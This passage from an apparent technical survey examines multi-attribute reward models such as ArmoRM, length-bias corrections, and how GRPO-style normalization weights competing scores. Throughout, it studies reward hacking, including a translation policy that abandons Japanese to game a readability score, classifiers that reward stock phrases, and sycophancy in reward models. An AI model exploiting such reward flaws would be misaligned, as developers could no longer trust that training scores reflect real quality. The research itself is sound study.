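The argument works best for a known flaw that has its own head. None of the 19 heads measures flattery, and if the honesty head mistakes a dishonest reply for an honest one, the breakdown just shows a high honesty score. The breakdown gives each head's share of the total but doesn't explain why a head scored the reply as it did. During training, the policy receives only R, so exploiting a flaw in R earns the same reward whether or not anyone can read the breakdown. Someone still has to notice the flaw and change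 the reward.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, estimated how much each of the network's 64 internal components contributed to the score, then replaced each component's activity with its activity from the worse reply and measured how much the score changed. For ArmoRM, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.28 on a helpfulness pair, 0.13 on a correctness pair and 0.08 on a safety pair. The test used only one pair for each quality, but its results don't support inferring a component's causal effect from its estimated contribution.

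Nadaf also compared plain replies with longer, more confident, more heavily formatted or more flattering versions. ArmoRM was neutral about length and strongly penalized flattery, but it rewarded confidence and formatting. He used only two or three pairs for each comparison, so these results are tentative. They are consistent with a correction that removes length bias, as intended, but not other biases.

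RM-Bench is a larger test of bias towards style. ArmoRM chose the better reply in 80.4% of the easy pairs, where style favours that reply, but only 55.8% of the hard pairs, where style favours the worse one. Several single-score models of the time did worse on the hard pairs, including Skywork-Reward v0.2 at 49.3%, so ArmoRM's explicit correction for length may have helped a little. Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 86.5% without one.

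The correction would also become less accurate during training. Its λ values fit the replies in UltraFeedback, which 17 models wrote in 2023, and a policy's replies become less like these as it is optimized. Suppose that λ for helpfulness is 0.5, but on the new replies the helpfulness head's score rises by 0.8 for every point of verbosity. The corrected score still rises by 0.3, so the policy is again rewarded for padding. If the head's score rises by only 0.2, the corrected score falls by 0.3 for each point of verbosity, even when the added detail is useful. Recomputing λ on the policy's current replies would be one remedy.

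Reading the components does not reveal whose preferences the weights express. If 70% of the pairs for a certain kind of question favour a detailed answer, the gate learns weights that favour detail and applies them to everyone who asks. A policy that maximizes the score will write the detailed answer every time, even for people who wanted a short one. This is also a majority of pairs, not of people. About a third of the gate's training pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the judgements.

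### ArmoRM as a training signal

Training a policy on ArmoRM requires accounting for its small reward scale. When Nadaf averaged the heads equally, the typical gap between better and worse replies was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 4.5 to 9.4 for Skywork-Reward v0.2. A KL penalty with β at 0.1 can easily outweigh gaps as small as ArmoRM's, so a penalty that suits Skywork-Reward could almost stop learning with ArmoRM.

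Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, used ArmoRM's separate scores to study what happens when users' preferences differ from those in the training data. Their method builds on REBEL, an algorithm that samples two replies, A and B, and adjusts the policy until

(1/η) × [log(P(A) / P_old(A)) − log(P(B) / P_old(B))] = r(A) − r(B)

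Here P_old is a reply's probability before the update and η sets the size of the step. If A leads B by 0.2 and η is 10, the update's target ratio of A's probability to B's is about 7.4 times the old ratio. Sahu and Wells added distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst case among data distributions within a set distance of the training data.

Their method beat both ordinary training and earlier robust methods on mixtures of preferences that the policy had not seen in training. The experiment requires separate scores so that researchers can change the mixture and measure how the policy does under the new one. Because ArmoRM's own scores define the benchmark, success on it shows that a policy can still do well when the weights change, but doesn't show that the heads measure what their names suggest.

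## 2024–2026: Whether the separate scores measure separate things

ArmoRM's honesty head predicts the honesty rating that GPT-4 would give a reply. The prediction may track honesty or something that usually accompanies it, such as general quality. Scores meant to measure different things can overlap for at least three reasons: raters let their overall impression of a reply influence every rating, several heads draw on the same features, and length or style raises many scores at once.

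### How closely the scores move together

Tsoi and Dönmez compared the human ratings in HelpSteer with the scores that ArmoRM's matching heads gave to another model's replies. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness, and also covers the ratings in the later dataset *HelpSteer2*.

| Attribute | HelpSteer ratings | HelpSteer2 ratings | ArmoRM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
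| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.07 |

In ArmoRM's scores, about 4% of the variation in correctness was independent of helpfulness, compared with 27% in the original ratings. For the heads trained on GPT-4's ratings, honesty and helpfulness were also more strongly correlated in the scores (0.87) than in the ratings (0.64).

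Part of the increase may come from the ratings and the scores covering different replies. Regression could also produce it, because a head reproduces only the part of a rating that can be predicted from the features, and general quality is probably easier to predict than the finer distinctions between attributes. The figure for coherence in *HelpSteer2* is low because stronger models wrote those replies and nearly all the replies were coherent, so the ratings varied little.

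Psychologists call the first cause of overlap the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for it in human ratings back to 1920 and gives it as a reason to have AI judges rate one criterion at a time. But a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because a well-argued essay is often well organized too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model had accounted for each essay's quality. Across 12 AI judges, the raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, while the remaining correlation averaged 0.26. That average was well above the figure for one group of trained human raters and about the same as the figure for another. When people and AI judges scored the same traits, the human figure was higher, so AI ratings don't necessarily show a stronger halo effect than human ratings.

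In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two AI judges distinguished four criteria for summaries about as sharply as experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers did. The paper warns against inferring a judge's internal structure from correlations between its scores.

Looking inside reward models gives some evidence on the second cause. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) identified the most important neurons in a reward model for helpfulness and in another for harmlessness. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets of the same size, even though the goals often conflict.

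Nadaf compared the directions in feature space that correspond to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. ArmoRM's cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.92 for the single-score Skywork-Reward v0.2. The internal components that contributed most to the score also differed more between qualities in ArmoRM than in Skywork-Reward. ArmoRM's heads therefore differ from one another, though some pairs are nearly identical.

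Overlap changes what a set of weights means. Take three scores with the same spread and equal weights. If two of them correlate at 0.98 and the third is independent, the pair accounts for 80% of the variation in the total, not two thirds. The developers of a medical system described in *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) correct for this by multiplying each score's weight by

1 / (1 + sum of the sizes of its correlations with the other scores)

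This gives the two overlapping scores a weight of 0.51 each and the third a weight of 1, so the pair counts about as much as one independent score. But the formula ignores the sign of a correlation. If helpfulness and safety correlate at −0.6, each score's weight drops to 0.63, even though conflicting scores are not redundant.

### ODIN: a head that absorbs length

Length is the best-studied example of the third cause. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of its verbosity score after training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, dealt with length during training instead. They gave a reward model a quality head, Q, and a length head, L, and discarded L before training the policy. The loss has three parts:

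- **Ranking:** −log σ([Q + L for the chosen reply] − [Q + L for the rejected reply])
- **Length:** |correlation of Q with token count| − correlation of L with token count
- **Orthogonality:** |w_Q · w_L|, where w_Q and w_L are the weights of the two heads

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the heads, so together they must account for the annotators' choices. The second pushes whatever correlates with length into L, and training applies it separately to the chosen and rejected replies. The third keeps the heads from using the same direction in the features. Setting w_Q to zero would satisfy this third part, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues fixed the size of both weight vectors. They gave every part a weight of 1, which worked reasonably well without much tuning.

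They trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, and tested on held-out pairs:

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the better reply is longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the better reply is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

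The correlation with length almost vanished, and accuracy fell only slightly. Yet the quality head still did worse than chance when the better reply was the shorter one. One explanation is that the loss measures correlation across many prompts at once. For example, if two replies to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 5 and 6, and two replies to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score 4.5 and 5.5, the correlation over all four is zero, but the longer reply to each prompt scores a full point higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a correction fitted across prompts may not carry over to choosing among replies to a single prompt, which is what matters in training.

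Even so, training with ODIN improved the policies. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with two reinforcement-learning algorithms under many settings. They compared policies whose replies had similar lengths so that the GPT-4 judge's bias toward long answers could not distort the result. From about 210 tokens upwards, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained on the ordinary reward model, even when the latter runs also used length penalties, capped rewards and more computation. Eight students who rated replies to 60 prompts per comparison also preferred ODIN's, most clearly at greater lengths.

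### Attribute ratings as protection against hacking

ODIN removes one bias that its developers named in advance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested whether ratings of several attributes protect against flaws that nobody has named. Their reward model, SMORM, has one head for overall preference and a set of heads for attributes such as correctness and coherence. Training minimizes

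Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs + squared error on attribute ratings

ArmoRM's developers froze the network before fitting its heads. In SMORM, both losses also adjust the shared network, so the attribute ratings can change the features that the preference head uses. Zhang and colleagues tried three rewards: the preference head alone, the average of the attribute heads, and the average of both.

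They also offer a theoretical argument. If the attribute ratings tend to rise with overall preference, then for every reply

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

with c and ε constant. A policy that earns a high preference score would thus have to keep its attribute scores above some floor, even if the reward ignores them. The guarantee is weak. The features are bounded, so a large enough ε makes the inequality true for any two linear heads, and the theorem puts no useful limit on ε. It also covers only the average, which leaves room for one attribute to collapse, and it concerns predicted scores, not actual honesty or correctness. And the argument depends on the attributes moving together with overall preference, so it draws on the overlap between scores and not on their separateness.

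A second theorem holds that joint training makes both heads more accurate, given enough data, because each loss helps to estimate the shared features. Consistent with this, the attribute heads with Mistral 7B as the base scored 66.0 on RewardBench when trained alone and 79.9 when trained jointly. An 8-billion-parameter version with a gate matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 using 20,000 rated replies, compared with ArmoRM's 585,400. Extra data doesn't fully explain such gains, because the attribute heads still gained about six points when Zhang and colleagues made the preference pairs from the attribute ratings themselves.

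The tests under optimization matter more here. Zhang and colleagues trained small reward models on one collection of preferences, then optimized against them on prompts from another, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the standard of true quality. They kept only rated replies that also appeared in the preference pairs, so the ratings added labels but no new text. They tested best-of-n up to n = 405.

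| Reward | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| GRM (a reward model that also trains on writing text) | Rose | Fell |
| ODIN | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Preference and attribute models trained separately, then averaged | Rose steadily | Rose, but less than with an ordinary reward model |
| SMORM | Rose most | Rose most |

When the prompts came from the same collection as the training data, PPO against an ordinary reward model led to the usual overoptimization, but the gold score rose throughout the run with SMORM. With a larger reward model and unfamiliar prompts, there was no clear reward hacking with the ordinary model either, though SMORM still did better.

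This experiment is the best direct evidence that attribute ratings make a reward harder to hack, but it doesn't favour keeping the scores separate. Policies trained on the preference head alone did about as well as those trained on both sets of heads. The ratings helped by improving the features, and a single score computed from those features was then enough. Averaging in scores from a separately trained attribute model could do harm, because that model was weak. The gold model measures overall preference, so the experiment can't show whether SMORM's policies became more correct or more coherent. It also lacked a control that replaced the attribute ratings with a second rating of overall quality, which would have shown whether the attributes themselves mattered.

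### What can be edited in a reward head

A reward head is a list of weights, which makes some biases easy to remove after training. Fein and colleagues gave reward models correct solutions to mathematics problems in concise and verbose versions, averaged the features for each version, and took the difference as a length direction p. They then replaced the features h with

h − (p · h)p

which deletes whatever lies along that direction. The method worked on three biases in most of the five reward models they tested: length, the position of an answer in a list, and a dislike of expressed uncertainty. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 slipped only from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three edits in place.

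The bias against expressions of uncertainty matters for any score named "honesty". Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and every model scored a blunt wrong answer above a hesitant one. An older model favoured verbose answers, but this length bias had reversed in several recent models, whose developers had curated their data against verbosity. These models marked down long correct solutions so much that short wrong ones could score higher.

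Two biases were hard to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model had scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an agreement direction reduced this bias but had side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

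Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the head's weights w instead of the features:

w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

where C is the direction that varies with an attribute such as length or confidence. Since the head is linear, at λ = 1 this gives exactly the same scores as deleting C from the features. What differs is how the method finds C, and that it chooses λ for each attribute and then picks the edits that matter most for each new dataset, without needing to see which replies people preferred. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the worse reply, average accuracy over five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

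Policies trained on an edited reward model were less verbose and less sycophantic, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5, with similar overall quality. This doesn't contradict the failure that Fein and colleagues report, because a policy that agreed less in general would be judged less sycophantic but would fail a test that also requires agreeing with users who are right.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) identified neurons inside a reward model that tracked five style features, such as bold text and exclamation marks, and fixed them at their median values. The edit changed under 2% of neurons, mostly in early layers, and barely affected benchmark accuracy. But after DPO on labels from the edited 2-billion-parameter reward model, Llama 3 8B won 41.9% of length-adjusted comparisons, compared with 37.5% using labels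 from the unedited model and 40.6% using labels from a 70-billion-parameter model.

All three groups edited models that output a single score. The same algebra would apply to each head of a per-value model, but someone would have to decide what counts as a bias for each head. For example, expressed uncertainty is relevant when scoring honesty but not when scoring brevity.

### How accurate Schwartz classifiers have become

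Classifiers of Schwartz values have improved slightly since 2021. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) replicated a newer classifier trained on ValueNet's data and measured a weighted F1 of 0.66. Accuracy on power was 55%, up from 35% for BERT in the original work, but accuracy on self-direction and security was still only 52% and 51%. Accuracy on conformity reached 82%, but F1 was only 0.57 when every label counted equally, which suggests that the classifier does well mainly on the most common label.

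Finding which of the 19 refined values a sentence expresses is harder. Some values are very rare, and humility appears in 0.24% of sentences. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained a classifier on 44,758 sentences and reached an average F1 of 0.293 across the values. A prompted 72-billion-parameter language model scored lower, at 0.243. Neither score is comparable with 0.66, because ValueNet's task names the value in advance and its test set leaves out the sentences that raters disagreed about.

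Yeste and Rosso tested whether the circle of values could help the classifier. They spaced the 19 values evenly around it and tried two ways of using the distances between them. The first penalized the classifier during training for putting probability on values far from the correct one. F1 rose to 0.296, but the increase was within the noise, and a circle with the values in random order gave 0.295. When a variant gave partial credit to neighbouring values, training failed, with an F1 of 0.165.

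The second left the classifier alone and changed how its probabilities became labels. Each possible set of labels received

(sum of each label's margin over its threshold, in log-odds) + up to 0.1 for each pair of neighbours − 0.2 for each pair of opposites

and the highest total won. A penalty of 0.2 can overturn only close calls. With a threshold of 50%, for example, one opposing value removes a label only if its probability is below 55%. The method changed the labels of 2.5% of sentences. The errors became more consistent with the theory, with a combined measure of their distance from the correct values falling from 0.563 to 0.548. Neither a random circle nor distances based on which values occur together in the data achieved this, so the order of Schwartz's circle does carry information.

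F1 stayed at 0.294, though, and Yeste and Rosso had chosen their settings so that it would not fall. More orderly errors also have a drawback when the scores are used as a reward, because a value vector that fits the circle looks more trustworthy but is no more likely to be right.

### Steering by prompt, scored by the same classifier

Abbo and Belpaeme used their classifier to test whether a prompt alone, without further training, can make a model express a chosen value. They gave a 13-billion-parameter chatbot 1,000 dialogues and asked for a short response, with or without an instruction to align it with a named value. They added one point for each dialogue that gained or kept the value, subtracted one for each that lost it and half a point for each that never showed it, then rescaled the total to a range of 0 to 1. Naming the value raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.83.

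The classifier found the requested value in 82% of cases, compared with 55% under the neutral prompt. The 55% is suspicious because it means the classifier found, on average, five or six of the ten values in a single short exchange where nobody had asked for any. In Yeste and Rosso's human-labelled data, about half of the sentences express no value, and the rest rarely express more than one. Some of the increase could therefore come from replies that mention a value's typical words. Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge that their results depend strongly on the classifier. They checked it against ValueNet's labelled sentences, but nobody rated the chatbot's replies.

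### A small error under a search for high scores

A classifier's accuracy is measured on a test set, but a policy trained on its scores shifts towards whatever texts it scores highly. For example, a benevolence classifier might detect 80% of benevolent replies and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If 5% of a chatbot's replies are benevolent, the classifier is right 89.5% of the time, which is better than any of the Schwartz classifiers above. But it flags 4% of all replies correctly and 9.5% wrongly, so only about 30% of the flagged replies are benevolent.

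If the chatbot writes 16 replies to each prompt and keeps one that the classifier flags, the share of flagged replies rises from 13.5% to 90%, while the share of benevolent ones rises from 5% to 27%. The gap between the two shares grows from 8.5 percentage points to 63. Drawing more replies can't close it, because the benevolent share levels off at 30%.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same ceiling if the score is yes or no. The optimal policy for such a reward multiplies the probability of every flagged reply by the same factor, which leaves the proportion of true and false positives among them unchanged. With a graded score, the outcome depends on which replies score highest. If a stock phrase about caring for one's family scores 0.95 and real help with a problem scores 0.85, more training favours the phrase, and the share of benevolent replies can fall while the benevolence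 score keeps rising.

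## 2025–2026: Why scores with a wide spread dominate group-based training

Even an accurate value score can have almost no effect on the policy if it varies less than the scores added to it. This is easiest to see in GRPO, which rates each reply against others sampled for the same prompt.

### From a group of replies to an update

GRPO turns the reward R of each reply into an advantage:

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

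Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Developers use the group's mean reward as an estimate of the expected reward on the prompt, so they don't have to train a second network to predict it.

Developers with several scores usually add them first and apply the formula to the total. Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score from a Bradley-Terry model, which can range over many points, to an honesty score between 0 and 1, with equal weights. (The numbers are invented.)

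| Reply | Helpfulness | Honesty | Total | Advantage from the total | Advantage if each score is normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1.19 | −0.48 |
| B | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | −0.30 | 0.63 |
| C | 5 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.30 | −0.63 |
| D | 7 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 1.19 | 0.48 |

Advantages computed from the total score rank the four replies in the same order as helpfulness. Reply B is the most honest, but training makes it less likely. The advantages correlate with honesty at −0.74, so the update favours less honest replies. Tripling the weight on honesty doesn't change the order. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2.58 and honesty only 0.29, so honesty would need a weight of about 8.8 to have equal influence.

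The last column shows the total after applying GRPO's formula to each score separately. Reply B gets −0.39 for helpfulness and 1.02 for honesty, so its total is the highest of the four.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, would not stop scores with a wide spread from dominating. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that every reply in a group has the same divisor. Removing it therefore changes the size of the group's update but not the relative influence of the scores.

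### MO-GRPO and the translator that stopped translating

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the correlation between each score and the advantage in a very large group. If the scores are uncorrelated with each other, this correlation is the score's standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Their method, also called MO-GRPO, normalizes each score within the group before adding, as in the last column above. Both correlations then become 0.71. With K uncorrelated scores, each correlation is 1/√K. Multiplying a score by a constant no longer matters, so developers can combine reward models without first matching their scales.

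The first test of MO-GRPO was a simple choice among 50 options, each with a hidden quality. Three scores measured that quality, with noise of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also fell as the first rose. GRPO learned the two less noisy scores slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The test suits MO-GRPO because the score with the widest spread was mostly noise.

In the translation experiments, one score measured accuracy (BLEURT) and another measured readability. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. The win rates come from GPT-4o-mini, which compared the trained models' translations with the untrained model's.

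| Training | Accuracy, Japanese | Readability, Japanese | Win rate, Japanese | Outputs not in Chinese | Win rate, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% | 70.7% | 28.3% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% | 5.6% | 71.7% |

The Japanese readability score penalizes difficult Japanese words. Under GRPO, the policy avoided these words by no longer writing in Japanese. In one example, it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. The same thing happened with Chinese, where most outputs were in another language.

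Ichihara and colleagues later fixed the Chinese readability score by adding a large penalty for text in other languages. After this change, only 1.2% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, and its win rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Most of MO-GRPO's earlier lead on this task therefore came from giving less influence to a faulty score.

For instruction following, the MO-GRPO paper combined a general reward model that tends to prefer long replies with a score for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's average reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. The paper presents this as the right outcome when two important scores conflict, but such small changes also mean that training achieved very little.

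### GDPO and totals that hide differences

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same normalization for a different reason. For example, two replies might each be scored on two pass-or-fail tests. If the first reply fails both tests and the second passes one, their total scores are (0, 1). If the second reply passes both, the totals are (0, 2). GRPO turns either pair into advantages of (−0.71, 0.71), so a reply that passes two tests gets no larger an advantage than one that passes a single test. Normalizing each score separately and then adding the results gives (−0.71, 0.71) in the first case and (−1.41, 1.41) in the second.

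Here the right reply scores higher, but a larger lead does not produce a larger update. This problem is different from variance dominance, which makes the wrong reply score higher in the honesty example.

Separate normalization doesn't preserve every difference. Suppose three replies score (1, 1, 0) on one test and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so that each totals 1. The normalized scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel out when the tests have equal weights. GDPO then gives all three replies zero advantage, although Liu and colleagues, who use this example, state that the advantages would be non-zero.

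GDPO multiplies each normalized score by its weight, adds the results, then normalizes the sums across all replies in the training batch. This last step keeps updates from growing as developers add scores, and training occasionally failed without it.

The researchers tested GDPO on tool calling, where the model had to write correct calls in a required format, and on mathematics, where each answer was limited to 4,000 tokens. The mathematics rows show results on AIME, a difficult competition.

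| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, mathematics accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, mathematics accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

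GDPO also beat GRPO on most of the other benchmarks, though sometimes narrowly. With three scores for code, the two methods' programs passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs.

GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation got the tool-calling format right 0% of the time, while ordinary GRPO reached 76.3%. The wider range of the correctness score, which ran from −3 to 3 while format ran from 0 to 1, doesn't explain this difference by itself, because both versions add the same two scores. A likelier explanation is that the responses in some groups differ only in format. Their total scores vary little, and the division scales their updates up to the usual size.

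### When changing the weights has little effect

Normalization puts scores on a common scale, so doubling a score's weight should double its influence, but one score may still be much easier to raise than another. In the mathematics experiments, the policy reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 points under either method. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

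Changing the reward itself worked better. When an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. With this reward, 12.3% of GDPO's answers exceeded the length limit, and the weights had more predictable effects.

Weights can work without such a condition when neither score is trivial to satisfy. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO to train a model that turns music files into short programs. One score measured how accurately the program reproduced the music, and a checklist measured how readable the code was. Raising the weight on readability made the code more readable and the music less accurate, as intended. The paper includes no comparison with ordinary GRPO.

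### Normalizing against the starting model

The medical system in *Quark Medical Alignment* also puts its scores on a common scale, but it doesn't recalculate that scale for each group. Before reinforcement learning, its developers sampled many replies from the starting model and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each score. Throughout training, each score becomes

(score − μ) / σ, limited to the range from −5 to 5

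They call this reference-frozen normalization. They freeze the numbers because the policy changes quickly early in training, so a scale based on its latest replies would keep shifting. The upper limit also keeps extreme scores from earning extra reward, somewhat like a proxy point, although nobody set it by checking where quality peaks.

Another advantage of freezing the scale is that the format score loses influence once nearly every reply has the correct format, because the score then hardly varies. GDPO would instead enlarge the small differences that remain. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) addresses this by adding a factor to GDPO that reduces the weight of scores the policy has already mastered.

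But a frozen σ mixes differences between prompts with differences between replies to the same prompt. Suppose an honesty score varies ten times as much between topics as it does among replies about the same topic. Dividing by the overall spread leaves the score with little influence within each group, where GRPO makes its comparisons. Ichihara and colleagues tried fixed statistics for translation and saw no reward hacking, but MO-GRPO did slightly better. They also warn that the averages differ by type of text. Llama's readability score, for example, averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

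The medical developers did not test frozen normalization on its own. They found that a common scale wasn't enough to keep the weights stable when they adjusted them to make every score contribute equally. The policy learned formatting quickly, so the system cut the formatting weight and raised the weights on harder goals. Formatting then got worse, its weight rose again, and the cycle repeated. The weights were more stable when they rose for scores that were far below target or showed high risk. On 100 difficult medical questions, physicians found 9 severe errors with these weights and 21 with equal contributions.

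### How small differences become large rewards

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect multiplies each raw score by w/σ, where w is the chosen weight and σ is the score's standard deviation among the replies to that prompt. Each point therefore counts more when the score varies less. Even a score that is almost the same for every reply can contribute a great deal, though it contributes nothing if there is no variation at all.

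Suppose three of four replies score 0.600 for honesty and the fourth scores 0.601. Even if the honesty model is accurate only to within 0.05, the fourth reply gets an honesty advantage of 1.25. With a lead of 0.5, it would have got 1.50. Both figures include the constant of 0.0001 that developers commonly add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) credits this constant with steadying nearly equal scores, but it has little effect unless the spread is also tiny.

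Yes-or-no scores mostly avoid the problem because, among four replies, their standard deviation is 0.50 or 0.58 whenever they vary at all. The learned value scores in ArmoRM or BaseAlign are continuous, so they are more exposed to it. On a harmless prompt, where every reply is safe, GDPO would give tiny differences in the safety score as much influence as large ones on a dangerous prompt. ArmoRM's gate is meant to give the safety score less influence on harmless prompts than on dangerous ones.

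Ordinary GRPO can amplify noise too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's updates that quadruples when the reward's standard deviation halves, other things being equal. If two scores conflict, their total may also vary little even though each varies a lot. But GRPO at least keeps a noisy score with a narrow spread small relative to one with a wide spread.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *DVAO* that scores with a wide spread should dominate, because a wide spread indicates a strong learning signal and a narrow one often reflects noise. They multiply each normalized score by its original standard deviation, which cancels the separate division and restores the ordinary sum. The resulting update differs from GRPO's only in overall size. The disagreement is about what a narrow spread means, since a safety score may vary little because it is noisy or because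 serious violations are rare.

In their mathematics experiments, GDPO's average accuracy fell to 13.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 14.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 39.0% and 46.3% when they added the scores before normalizing them. Nearly all of GDPO's answers met the length limit. Separate normalization without GDPO's batch step reached 38.8% and 45.4%, so separate normalization alone can't explain the low accuracy. The batch step or some other difference in training must have contributed, although Liu and colleagues had found that the batch step made training more stable.

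Hu and colleagues found little difference between GRPO and GDPO. They used seven scores, most of them yes-or-no, to train models of four sizes to write code. The two methods' average test results were within 0.2 points of each other for three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. The method Hu and colleagues proposed, which keeps GRPO's ordinary sum and changes only the divisor, beat both on average.

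### Overlapping scores and wrong scores

Whether to normalize the scores before or after adding them also depends on what the developer meant by the weights. Olaleye and colleagues note that if the weights apply to the raw scores, adding first is correct. A developer who has decided that one point of safety is worth two of helpfulness would not want that ratio to change with every prompt.

Normalization also leaves overlap in place, so two closely correlated scores still outweigh an independent one. Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the overlap by whitening, which converts the scores into uncorrelated components before applying the weights. With weights a and b, the less heavily weighted of two scores gets a negative effective weight once their correlation exceeds

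2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening makes the smaller weight negative when the correlation between the two scores exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment where the accuracy and format scores were nearly identical, training lowered the format score from 0.67 to 0.13. If ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores kept their correlation of 0.98 during training, whitening would make the smaller weight negative whenever it was less than about 82% of the larger.

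None of these methods can correct a score that is wrong. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number never changes how a score ranks the replies, so a benevolence classifier that scores a stock phrase above real help will still do so. Giving every score equal influence can make matters worse when some scores are less reliable than others, as Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge. For example, MO-GRPO would give ValueNet's near-random power score the same weight as its much more accurate conformity score.

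## 2025–2026: Checklists of criteria as rewards and how models game them

ArmoRM scores every reply on the same 19 attributes and changes only their weights from prompt to prompt. In 2025, researchers began to vary the criteria by prompt too. One language model writes a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. Another language model, the grader, decides which items a reply meets, and the weighted share of items met becomes the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places these checklists midway between fixed principles that apply to every prompt and self-evolving criteria, which change with the policy during training.

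### A new checklist for each prompt

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. The reward was

(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls had a weight of 0.9 and described an error that the reply should avoid. An invented checklist for the earlier question about a herbal sleep supplement might look like this:

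| Criterion | Weight | Reply A (long, cautious) | Reply B (short, confident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the evidence is weak | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Warns against combining it with sedatives | 1.0 | Not met | Not met |
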